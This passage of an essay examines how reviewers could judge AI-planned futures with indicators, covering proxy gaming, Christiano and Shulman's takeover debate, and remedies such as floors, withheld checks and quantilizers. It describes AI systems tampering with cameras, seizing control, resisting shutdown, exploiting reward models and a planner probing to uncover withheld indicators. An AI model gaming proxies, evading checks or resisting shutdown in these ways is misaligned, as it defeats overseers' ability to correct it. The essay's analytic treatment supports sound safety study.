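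The second premise is therefore weaker for the experience machine than philosophers used to think. Hedonists might approve of a plan that put everyone in machines, and quite a few other people might prefer the machines if reality were unpleasant enough. Hedonists can't defend Bostrom's unconscious society this way, because it contains no pleasure. Someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what one wants might defend it, but only if they accept that a system can want things without feeling anything.

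Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why disagreements about what makes a life good seldom affect ordinary policy. Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing: good experiences, getting what one wants, and having certain goods such as knowledge and friendship. Giving a poor family money, schooling or medicine usually helps on all three. A very advanced civilisation could design beings that did well on one account but not on the others, such as "happiness machines" that felt bliss but never grew or made their own choices. The commission's indicators have so far worked well enough for people who hold different accounts, but might not under this plan.

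### Bostrom's solved world

Ten years after he described the Disneyland without children, Bostrom published a much more hopeful book, *Deep Utopia* (2024). It is about a "solved world", where technology is so advanced that people no longer need to do anything. Machines would do their jobs, and might also choose their clothes and raise their children better than they could. A pill could replace exercise. People often object that such a life would be pointless.

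Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose might disappear, but he thinks people could still have great pleasure, rich experiences of art and nature, and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players do in games, and keep up traditions and relationships in which a machine could not replace them. If he is right, some of the horror people feel at a workless, drug-assisted future may come from imagining it badly, or from pride in overcoming problems that would no longer exist.

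His solved world would score much like an improved *Brave New World*, with long lives, little work and drugs that raise satisfaction to 9.2. Huxley didn't think a drug was enough to make a society bad, and in his last novel, *Island* (1962), the people of a society he admired take one too. The commission would learn more by asking whether people could refuse the drug, read what they liked and change their government.

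The common-sense utopia is harder to call bad, because it would be far better than any country today. Moorhouse and MacAskill count the best future as more than twice as good as this utopia if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia. By their definition, anyone who thinks the utopia loses most of the possible value must prefer the coin toss. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and many people would take the guaranteed utopia.

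They answer that it is surprisingly hard to state a consistent moral view on which such futures are nearly as good as possible. If value grows in proportion to resources, one solar system is worth almost nothing compared with the 20 billion galaxies that people might reach. A moral view could instead put a ceiling on value. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a little suffering in a vast civilisation can cancel most of the good. The view that avoids both problems has other problems that they think make it implausible.

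A reader might reasonably trust the judgment about the utopia more than the theories that conflict with it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a defender of the framework also warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value would be barren. Today's world might have only such a fraction even without its pain. A critic in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* has the opposite worry, that multiplying scores between 0 and 1 leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A common-sense utopia that depended on billions of suffering digital minds might be such a future. Without that suffering, the utopia shows that two futures with the same scores can differ enormously in value, but not that a high-scoring future can be bad. The difference in value matters if approving one future rules out the other.

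### Wrong indicators, or too few?

A defender of indicators could reply that the commission's list is too short. This is mostly right for Huxley's society, because adding indicators for political rights, censorship and the freedom to leave would reveal its faults. The commission could also ask how many people would be living in experience machines and how many hours they would spend with other real people. An independent inspector would have to collect these figures, because the people in the machines would not know the answers.

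For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures:

- the share of GDP that goes to workers, and separately the share that goes to AI systems
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make
- the amount that AI systems spend without supervision
- the proportion of widely read and watched material that people create.

These would be useful warnings, but some are ambiguous. For example, workers' share of income would also fall to almost nothing in Bostrom's solved world, where people might have all the influence they wanted. Others would be easy to manipulate. A planner could raise the share of decisions that people make by having a person sign whatever the AI system recommends. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that researchers often have no outside reference point for judging how well a whole economy or state serves people.

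More indicators would not help with the unconscious society until scientists knew how to detect consciousness, and a wrong test could be worse than none. Statisticians could count digital minds and settled planets, but they could not determine whether the common-sense utopia falls short, because that depends on moral questions such as how much it matters that more happy people could exist.

The list could also be missing something that nobody has thought of. A commission would add freedom and contact with reality because Huxley and Nozick have described futures without them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect their own catalogue of possible moral mistakes to be very far from complete, and philosophers have only recently discussed several of its entries.

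### Could such a future last?

A forecast for year 30 describes only that year, so it doesn't show whether a bad outcome would last. If society soon recovered from a bad future of this kind, approving it by mistake would do much less harm. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman discussed this possibility in the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano's essay about a society drifting towards whatever is easy to measure.

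Shulman complained that readers would think AI systems never took control by force. Christiano agreed that force would matter later. But he thought that if the only problem was specifying goals, developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people. For example, the systems could do only what they predicted would lead to videos that people rated as acceptable. Those videos would "still look fine" when things had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require grasping facts beyond human comprehension. He granted that this stage could be short. If people had built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, he wasn't sure anyone would care what had happened in 2048.

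Shulman pointed out that an AI system might get good videos by tampering with the cameras. Christiano replied that most ways of doing this would pass through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI system could recognise. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but late.

Shulman then argued that worlds where people keep only partial control of the future are unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on Facebook. If they had lost the power to undo the damage, they would lose nearly all control of the future. He allowed one exception, in which AI systems took over some countries while others solved the problem in time and kept control of their own AI systems and robot armies.

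Rohin Shah, another researcher, was also fairly optimistic, because he thought AI systems could help people reason better as the problems became harder. The commenter SoerenMind doubted that repair would be so easy, because people might ask partly aligned systems to improve alignment and get solutions that aimed at the wrong thing. Asking them would be safe if people could check the solutions, but then supervising the systems would not have been very hard in the first place. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Christiano's scenario already described the present, which suggests that a society can drift towards measurable goals for a long time without recovering or collapsing.

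Shulman's argument is most convincing where people know something is wrong and still have the power to act, as with Facebook. Christiano's earlier remark about the videos partly answers it, since people who see nothing wrong have no reason to fix anything. Huxley's citizens want nothing different, and the people in the experience machine don't know they are in one. Nobody in the unconscious society could regret it. These futures might last a very long time.

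People have often lived under terrible governments, but Kulveit and colleagues note that these governments eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they depended on human workers and soldiers. A state that ran on AI systems would not have this weakness, and they think people's loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

If people do notice the problem but can't act, they could lose control quickly. Christiano suggested that a takeover might follow within about a year of things going wrong. A planner could then correctly forecast that every light on the commission's card would be green in year 30 while expecting people to lose control of the country in year 31, which the card doesn't cover.

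## Do indicators judge the progress of a civilisation better than intuition does?

If the commission distrusted its scorecard, its members would still have to vote, and most would rely on their own sense of whether the plan would make the country better. Defenders of indicators have good evidence against this. Experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas, and the public is badly mistaken about how the world is changing.

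### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by a sociologist named Burgess. He listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

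In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between the predictions of experts and those of formulas. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In one comparison, counsellors predicted new students' college grades using test scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation that used only one test score and the school grades was about as accurate for women and more accurate for men.

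William Grove later collected 136 studies of predictions as different as medical diagnoses, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Experts clearly better | 8 | 6% |

A clear win meant a difference about as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information that went into the formula and more. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight studies that experts won, and training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less. That is fair for a hospital choosing a method, but on accuracy alone formulas clearly won only about half of the studies.

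The usual explanation is that people are good at collecting information but bad at combining it. An expert may give the same fact more weight on Monday than on Friday, while a formula always gives it the same weight.

Recent comparisons mostly give the same result, by smaller margins. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* found that AI systems detected 87.0% of skin cancers and clinicians detected 79.8%. The AI systems also correctly recognised slightly more of the harmless marks, 77.1% compared with 73.6%. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists correctly predicted whether patients would stop injuring themselves 63% of the time, and a machine-learning model did so 67% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. The therapists were no more accurate when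 they felt confident, and they did not improve as they treated more patients.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is closer to the commission's work. Over nearly two decades, he asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

### Impressions of a changing world

People also misjudge their own societies. For *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 177 survey questions, put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019, on whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. They were as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

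If morality had been declining for 70 years, people's descriptions of the present should have become steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore found 107 questions about the present that survey organisations had asked repeatedly between 1965 and 2020, such as whether people had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The answers barely changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

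That figure is weaker evidence against a decline than it seems, because individual answers vary so much. If the share of people who said yes to a question had fallen steadily from 45% to 36%, the year would still explain only about 0.3% of the variation. The data could therefore be consistent with a modest decline, but not with the steep one that people described.

The dates people give for the decline are also suspicious. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people had been in different years.

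| Year | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before | 5.14 |
| The year of birth | 5.13 |
| The year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants of every age thought the decline had begun at about the time they were born, but they thought the people they knew personally had become kinder. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive a decline because they hear mostly bad news about strangers and because bad memories fade faster than good ones, though they do not claim to have shown this.

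People judge the whole world even less accurately. Gapminder (2017), a foundation that promotes statistics on global development, asked people in 14 rich countries 12 questions with three possible answers each. They averaged 2.2 right answers, while random guessing would average 4. Ipsos (2017), a polling firm, published the answers of 10,024 adults in 12 of those countries to a question about extreme poverty. The share of the world's population living in extreme poverty had fallen by more than half over 20 years, but 61% of respondents thought it had almost doubled, 32% thought it had stayed about the same, and only 7% chose the correct answer, "almost halved". Gapminder's *Global Misconception Study 2019* (2019) found similar errors in 31 countries.

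Gapminder chose the questions, and most of them concern improvements that people overlook. Its co-founder Hans Rosling reports in *Factfulness* (2018) that most people correctly answered a question about whether experts expect the climate to get warmer. Pessimists should do better on a test about things that are getting worse, and some things are. Social Progress Imperative's *What GDP Misses About Global Progress* reports that the organisation's index of social progress rose for decades, then levelled off over the last ten years.

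### Predicting a number and judging a society

Illinois could find out which prisoners had failed on parole, and everyone could agree on what had happened, so the psychiatrists' predictions could be compared with the formula's. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, offers a modern justification of Meehl's result, but notes that it requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Nobody has a list of past civilisations marked "progressed" and "did not progress" that could be used to learn or test a formula.

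The commission can therefore use Meehl's result for only part of its task. If a minister's hunch about life expectancy in ten years differs from a statistical model's forecast, the commission should usually trust the model. This helps to close the forecasting gap. But these studies don't help with validity, because whether a country where people live for 300 years is better than this one is not a prediction that anyone can later check.

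Defenders of indicators can point to migration as something like an agreed outcome. Far more people move from poor countries to rich ones than the other way, and many of these migrants have relatives who can tell them what to expect. This is good evidence that income, health and safety go with lives that people want, at least among countries that exist today.

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on most Tuesdays, but someone learns he has just broken his leg. The formula's data include no broken legs, so a sensible person ignores the prediction. Meehl thought such cases were rare and that experts claim to see them far too often. In a country rebuilt by AI, they might be common, but the commission's members would not understand the country well enough to tell which new facts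 should overrule a prediction.

### Where to draw the poverty line

Even for familiar countries, someone has to choose an indicator and a threshold before anyone can calculate whether things are getting better. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that falling poverty is among the clearest signs of human progress, and in January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart making the same point. The anthropologist Jason Hickel replied in the Guardian that the line for extreme poverty, then $1.90 a day, was far too low. He preferred $7.40, which he considered closer to what people need for basic nutrition and normal life expectancy.

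| Poverty line | Share of people below it, 1981 | Share, 2013 | Number, 1981 | Number, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 a day | 42% | 11% | 1.9 billion | 0.8 billion |
| $7.40 a day | 71% | 58% | 3.2 billion | 4.2 billion |

Pinker could say that the share of people in poverty had fallen at any poverty line, because incomes had risen across most of the world, while Hickel could say that the number of people living on less than they needed had risen by a billion. Hickel also argued that poverty should be compared with the world's ability to end it, which had grown much faster than poverty had shrunk.

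They disagreed about the longer history too. Household surveys have covered much of the world only since 1981, so the part of Gates's chart that went back to 1820 relied on estimates of national income. Hickel objected that farmers who lost their common land and had to work for wages could appear richer in such estimates while having less to eat. Gapminder's *Fact Question 3*, which uses the $1.90 line, warns that even the modern figures are very uncertain, because the poorest people are mostly subsistence farmers and slum dwellers whose living conditions keep changing.

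The facts narrow this disagreement without settling it. Someone using Hickel's line could reasonably have told Ipsos that poverty had stayed about the same, but no line would support the 61% who thought it had almost doubled. Whether to count the share or the number of people in poverty, and how much income a decent life requires, are moral questions, which Pinker and Hickel could have answered differently even if they agreed on every figure in the table. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line to $3.00, partly because it had better data on prices and on poor countries' own poverty lines. Its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose by about 125 million, although nobody had become poorer.

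### Richer and shorter

Indicators can also move in opposite directions. In the decades before the American Civil War, output per person in the United States probably rose by more than half. Yet native-born white men born in 1860 were, on average, nearly 3 centimetres shorter than those born in 1830. Adult height depends partly on how well children eat and how often they fall ill, so economic historians use it as an indicator of health. Life expectancy seems to have fallen as well. Historians call this the antebellum puzzle. Possible explanations include crowded towns, diseases that spread along the new canals and railways, and higher meat and milk prices for many families.

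Much of the evidence that people became shorter comes from army records, and Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz pointed out that this could create a false decline. When civilian wages rise, tall and healthy men can find better work outside the army, so the average recruit gets shorter even if the population does not. Ariell Zimran later corrected for this kind of bias and still found a fall in height.

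A reviewer in 1830 with an accurate forecast of national income would have approved of the next thirty years, but she might not have if she had seen a forecast of people's heights instead. A dashboard like the one the UN experts propose would have included both, and she would still have had to decide which mattered more.

She would not have learned from either indicator that the number of slaves would double to about four million by 1860. Slave labour raised output, and the heights of white recruits did not reflect how slaves were treated. Abolitionists, some of them former slaves, saw most clearly what was wrong with the country, and they relied on moral argument and on accounts of what slavery was like. But intuition was no more reliable in general, since many white Americans felt sure that slavery was natural.

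### The vibecession

Americans have recently felt much worse about their economy than the statistics suggest. For decades, the University of Michigan's monthly index of consumer sentiment followed economic conditions closely. The economist Paul Krugman writes in *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes* that the sum of the inflation and unemployment rates was enough to predict the index fairly well. In 2022, the sum stopped predicting it. That year, the writer Kyla Scanlon coined the word "vibecession" for a time when people feel bad about an economy that looks reasonable in the figures.

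The gap widened in 2026. In January a separate index from the Conference Board, a business research group, fell to 84.5, its lowest in 12 years, while unemployment was about 4.4%, as Nesbit reports in *The Invisible Recession*. In April the Michigan index fell to 47.6, the lowest in its 74-year history, with unemployment at 4.3% and inflation at 3.3%, according to Latina Lista's *We Feel Bad About the Economy. That’s the Problem* (2026). The Michigan index set another record low in May, when GDP was growing and the stock market was reaching new highs.

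In a Harris poll for the Guardian in May 2024, 56% of Americans wrongly thought the country was in a recession, and 49% thought unemployment was at a 50-year high, when it was close to a 50-year low. Krugman rejects the claim that ordinary workers missed out on the recovery from the pandemic, and research by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew supports him. It found that the lowest-paid workers' wages rose faster than prices. Stefanie Stantcheva found in a 2024 study that people tended to credit pay rises to their own good work and blame inflation for eroding them, so a rise that kept up with prices still felt like a loss.

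People judged their own finances more favourably than the national economy. In the Federal Reserve's survey for 2023, 72% of adults said they were doing at least okay financially, but only 22% called the national economy good or excellent. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people also judged the morality of their own circle more favourably than that of strangers.

Economists who relied on the usual statistics also missed things, because they watched the inflation rate while shoppers noticed how high prices were. If prices rise by 9% one year and 2.5% the next, inflation has fallen sharply, but prices are still nearly 12% higher than they were two years before. Mint's *Why you feel so much worse about the economy today* reports that Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, recalls telling people the good news about inflation and hearing that eggs had gone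 from $1.50 to $4.50.

Borrowing costs were another omission. The American consumer price index has not included mortgage interest since 1983, so when interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, the inflation figures missed a large cost to people buying homes. Marijn Bolhuis, Judd Cramer, Karl Schulz and Lawrence Summers calculated in 2024 that including borrowing costs in measures of inflation could explain almost three-quarters of the unexplained gloom in 2023. People's feelings contained information that the official indicator lacked, and the economists found it by looking for a cause of those feelings.

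The sentiment index is also an indicator, and it has faults. Three of the Michigan survey's five main questions ask about the future, so statistics about the present cannot contradict the answers. Answers also depend heavily on politics. In April 2026, under a Republican president, the index stood at 31.8 among Democrats and 87.1 among Republicans. In *Good Macro, Bad Micro*, Bernstein cites a Chicago Federal Reserve paper that found that changes to the survey, including a move to online answers, had made the results more negative without altering the trend much. The Conference Board's index showed little of the gap between sentiment and economic statistics until 2025, perhaps because its questions make people think more about jobs than prices. Bernstein still thinks the gap is real, because a separate daily survey by Morning Consult was 23% below its pre-pandemic peak.

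High prices do not fully explain why the index is so low, since inflation was worse in the 1970s and the index never fell this far then. Joanne Hsu, who directs the Michigan survey, told Mint that people now see a constant stream of alarming headlines. Krugman thinks that Americans also resent being lied to about the economy. Neither explanation has been tested as thoroughly as the one about borrowing costs.

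By the end of September 2026, the statistics had begun to look worse too. *US consumer sentiment hits lowest level in more than a decade* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that sentiment was at its lowest since 2014, evidently on an index other than Michigan's, amid unexpectedly weak jobs figures and high energy prices. But people had been gloomy for four years, during most of which the economy grew. Pessimism that constant will eventually coincide with bad news, so it isn't good evidence that the public sensed trouble before statisticians could measure it.

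### When each is the better guide

Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the intuition of experts such as firefighters, worked together to find out when intuition can be trusted. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that it can be if the situation is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a good chance to learn its regularities through long practice and quick, clear feedback. For example, a nurse who has watched hundreds of newborn babies may recognise an infection before the test results arrive.

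Formulas also depend on future cases resembling past ones, because their weights are estimated from past cases. They do better than intuition where the clues are weak and people would use them inconsistently, provided that everyone agrees on the outcome to be predicted and nobody manipulates the inputs. Counts of deaths or hungry people don't need a formula, and they are a much better guide to distant places and long periods than impressions from the news.

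People still know more about their own circumstances and about harms that nobody has started to count, as American borrowers and former slaves did. They also have to decide which harms matter most, although they decide better if they know the figures.

The country in year 30 meets neither set of conditions. Nobody has lived in such a place or received any feedback about it, so the commission's unease is no more expert than its enthusiasm would be. There are no past cases to check the indicators against either, since the evidence linking income to a good life comes entirely from societies where people worked, aged and died within about a century.

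An American family in 1800 would have faced a milder version of this problem. If they had learned that the share of children dying before the age of five would fall from more than four in ten to fewer than one in a hundred, they would have expected a far better world than their own. If they had learned how people now marry, worship and spend their evenings, they might have expected a worse one. Most people today would say that the figure for child deaths was the better guide, though the same two centuries shaped the values they judge by. That figure was also easy to interpret, because a parent in either century knows what it means for a child to die. An income twenty times today's or a satisfaction score of 9.2 can mean very different things depending on how people live.

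## How can reviewers use indicators without letting them decide?

The commission could go wrong by trusting its scorecard or by trusting its members' feelings about a country none of them can picture. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to use indicators while limiting the harm of relying on them. Each works only if reviewers have certain knowledge or abilities, and they may lack some of these when the outcome is unfamiliar.

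### Floors in place of targets

A floor is a minimum value for an indicator. For example, the commission might insist that at least 99.9% of people have enough to eat. A plan that falls below the floor fails, and a plan that far exceeds it gets no extra credit. A limit on violent deaths works the same way. Dalrymple's limits on the worst harms are floors of this kind.

If a plan earns no extra credit for scoring above a threshold, the planner has less reason to push an indicator to extremes. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers. If their pay rises with their pupils' test scores, every teacher gains by teaching to the test. If they only have to reach a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can reach it without teaching to the test, and only bad teachers still need to. This works because the good teachers want something besides the money.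 Organisations that want only to pass, like some of the English ambulance services, may do only enough to pass.

In Neth's example, the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty. A planner that maximises happiness cuts beauty to zero, and total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If beauty had to stay at 3 or more, the planner would use only the spare resources, and total value would rise to 6.58. Now suppose people also care about friendship, but the planner still maximises only happiness. The limit on resources becomes 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 28, which leaves as much to spare as before.

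| Floors | Happiness | Beauty | Friendship | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 4.70 | 0 | 0 | 4.70 |
| Beauty at 3 | 4.25 | 3 | 0 | 7.25 |
| Beauty and friendship at 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 3 | 9.58 |

The minimum set for beauty does not stop the planner from using up friendship completely. In the last row, every feature that the planner isn't maximising stays at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the planner can then only make the world better, provided the proxy weighs the measured features correctly. But they admit that it is hard to make a system leave a large and unknown set of features alone. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a similar complaint about AI training, where limiting a system's behaviour replaces the problem of writing a good target with the problem of writing a good list of limits.

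Setting a floor for every feature of life would also rule out most large changes. People who live for 300 years can't keep marriage, careers and old age as they are now, so the commission would have to choose which features get a floor. It can do this without picturing life in year 30 if it chooses harms that would still matter in almost any society, such as hunger, violent death and untreated pain. Falling below one of these floors is a good reason to reject a plan, but staying above them all is only a weak reason to approve it.

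### Indicators withheld from the planner

Reviewers could also keep some indicators secret. If a planner doesn't know the commission will look at loneliness, for example, it has no reason to distort the loneliness figures, so they should remain about as informative as they were before anyone targeted them. The commission would need to either have someone other than the planner forecast these indicators or ask the planner for hundreds of forecasts without revealing which ones it used.

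A withheld indicator doesn't stay secret for long if the planner can try again after a rejection. Suppose the commission has withheld one of the UN experts' 31 indicators and rejects any plan that does badly on it. The planner can submit a plan that does well on about half of the 31 and badly on the others, and the verdict will show which group contains the withheld one. Five such plans are enough to identify it, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities.

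Letting a planner submit new plans after each rejection weakens the check, even if the planner learns nothing from the rejections, because a harmful plan can eventually pass by luck and look as though it passed a strict test. If each harmful plan has a 5% chance of passing, the commission has a 40% chance of approving at least one after ten such plans and a 90% chance after 45.

Laidlaw and colleagues found limits to a withheld check in an experiment with chatbots. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model to judge a chatbot trained on a small reward model. They did not train a chatbot on the large model, because they found that it could also be exploited with enough optimisation.

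The commission could use each withheld indicator only once, limit the number of submissions and refuse to explain its rejections. But a public body would struggle to decide the future of ten million people on secret grounds. A planner that had read most of what people have written could also guess many of the indicators that might be withheld. And secrecy would not help with figures such as average schooling, because a withheld indicator still has to be meaningful in year 30.

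### Changing the indicators as they fail

If any fixed proxy eventually fails, reviewers could replace it before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this succeeds. They define a feature's sensitivity as the extra value people would get from putting slightly more resources into it. At each review, people choose the most sensitive features as the new proxy, and the planner increases those until the next review.

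Suppose a planner has brought the happiness and beauty world to 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total value of 6. Adding a little more happiness now takes four times the resources of adding the same amount of beauty, so the reviewers tell the planner to maximise beauty instead. By the time happiness has fallen to 3, beauty has risen to 3.58 and the total value is 6.58. Happiness now takes fewer resources to increase than beauty, so the reviewers tell the planner to maximise happiness again. With frequent enough reviews, the world settles close to the best possible mixture.

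In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this works only under several conditions. The planner must not waste resources, because a planner that destroyed a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness could do serious harm before the next review. If people can't rule out such waste, the only safe choice is to switch the planner off at once. The world must also change only a little between reviews, so a planner that works ten times as fast needs reviews ten times as often. Finally, the planner must let people change its target.

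Neth objects that reviewers can calculate sensitivities only if they can measure every feature and know how much each contributes to the value of the world, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. In the example, the planner was maximising happiness because beauty was hard to measure, yet the reviewers switched to beauty because they could see how much of it was left.

A weaker version is still useful. People often find out that an indicator has failed without being able to measure what it missed, as American economists did with mortgage interest. A standing body like the one the UN experts want could then replace the indicator. This helps if the commission approves a plan in stages, but not if it has to choose indicators for year 30 before anyone has seen them fail.

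### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People make the best proxy they can and let the planner raise its value. They only have to recognise whether the world is getting better or worse, not measure how good it is. If the world is getting worse, they stop, try to make a better proxy and start again.

This strategy may not lead to the best world, and things may get worse from the first day, but it avoids the long decline that follows when nobody intervenes. In the happiness and beauty example, reviewers who noticed as soon as the planner began trading away beauty would keep the gain from the spare resources. If they noticed only after it had given up a whole unit of beauty, that gain would be gone.

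Neth thinks this is a plausible approach to public policy, but he describes several difficulties. The effects of a policy may be delayed. People may not be able to tell whether a plan is working, since a war or an earthquake could outweigh the benefits of a good plan and good luck could hide the harm from a bad one. Officials may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on. An AI system may also resist being switched off. Some evidence suggests that current models do, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

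People in the commission's country would have to notice the decline while living through it, which is easier than imagining it in advance. But Americans have told pollsters for 70 years that morality is declining, whatever was happening at the time. If the commission stopped a plan whenever most people thought things were getting worse, it would stop almost every plan, and officials would probably learn to ignore the alarm. People might also fail to notice a real decline if the plan had changed what they wanted, as happened to the man in Carroll's example who came to enjoy conspiracy theories.

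Stopping is also harder in a real country than in the model, where the world stays as it was when the planner switched off. A country that had closed its medical schools because machines treated everyone could stop the plan in a day but would need many years to train new doctors. The commission would have to protect the country's ability to undo the plan as well as the right to stop it.

This remedy can still work as a stopping rule that doesn't rely on a general sense of decline. The commission could decide beforehand to stop a plan if violent deaths exceed a fixed limit or the statistics office loses access to any region. Such a rule won't detect a slow loss of beauty or friendship, but officials can apply it without agreeing on whether life has improved.

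### Choosing a good plan at random

Other remedies limit how hard the planner searches. Researchers still propose this for badly specified goals, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several examples. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is among the best-known versions. It ranks a collection of ordinary plans, such as those competent people might write, by their forecast scores. It then picks one at random from the top tenth, or another top fraction, instead of taking the best.

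Suppose 1,000 ordinary plans have forecast gains spread evenly between 0 and 10. The plan with the highest forecast has a hidden loss of 200.

| How the planner chooses | Average forecast gain | Chance of the disaster | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 5 | 0.1% | 4.8 |
| At random from the top 100 | 9.5 | 1% | 7.5 |
| At random from the top 10 | Almost 10 | 10% | −10 |
| The best plan | 10 | 100% | −190 |

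Choosing from the top 100 plans gives most of the forecast gain with little of the risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, reports her proof that the expected hidden harm of choosing from the top tenth is at most ten times that of choosing an ordinary plan at random. For the top hundredth, it is at most 100 times.

The guarantee weakens if the planner makes many choices. If it chose from the top tenth every year for 30 years, the limit could grow tenfold each time, to 10³⁰. The guarantee also depends on how ordinary plans can go wrong. *when to use quantilization* says that if they can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden losses, only imitating ordinary plans is safe. The benefits of some might offset the losses of others on average, and the quantilizer might pick only the harmful ones. The post considers unlimited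 benefits and losses the realistic assumption for a fully general task, and planning a whole country is close to one.

A more basic problem for the commission is that people rarely write plans for 300-year lives. If only one ordinary plan in a million would achieve this, the planner would have to choose from roughly the top millionth to have a good chance of finding one, and the limit on hidden harm would be a million times the ordinary level. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this as a trade-off between power and safety. A planner that copies a good person is very unlikely to seize power, but also very unlikely to solve problems that good people can't. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search without limit, when ordinary plans are safe and mild selection is enough.

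### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a policy that people already trust, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. An indicator is a good proxy if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that policy leads to. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars help to manage traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when cars behave like human drivers. But a system that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway's entry roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

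Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for reaching situations that would be rare under the trusted policy. In simplified form, they prove that:

true gain ≥ (indicator's gain − *d* × √(1 − *r*²)) ÷ *r*

Here *r* is the correlation between the indicator and the true goal under the trusted policy, *d* measures how far the new situations are from the trusted ones, and both gains are in standard deviations. If *r* is 0.8 and the indicator rises by 1, a distance of 1.2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.35. At a distance of 2, the guaranteed minimum drops to −0.25, so the outcome could be worse than under the trusted policy.

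The table shows how well the method did when the researchers could check the true goal. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Maximising the indicator | Best version that stayed close | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
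| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

Staying close to a trusted policy prevented disaster in all three simulations. It also achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a fifth in the pandemic simulation, where the system set the level of lockdown and the indicator left out the political cost. The best pandemic policy was probably too different from the trusted one for the method to reach.

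The glucose simulation also shows that comparing actions isn't enough. A system that gave patients slightly less insulin each time acted almost like the trusted policy, but the patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a planner could take only steps that ordinary governments take and still bring a country to a condition no government has ever produced. The commission would have to compare the resulting conditions as well as the steps.

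People may not have a trusted policy to compare with, only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a prediction won't reliably control an advanced system. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor has seen too little to rule out much, so it may treat harmful actions as plausible for that person. Today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it could matter in practice. They suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

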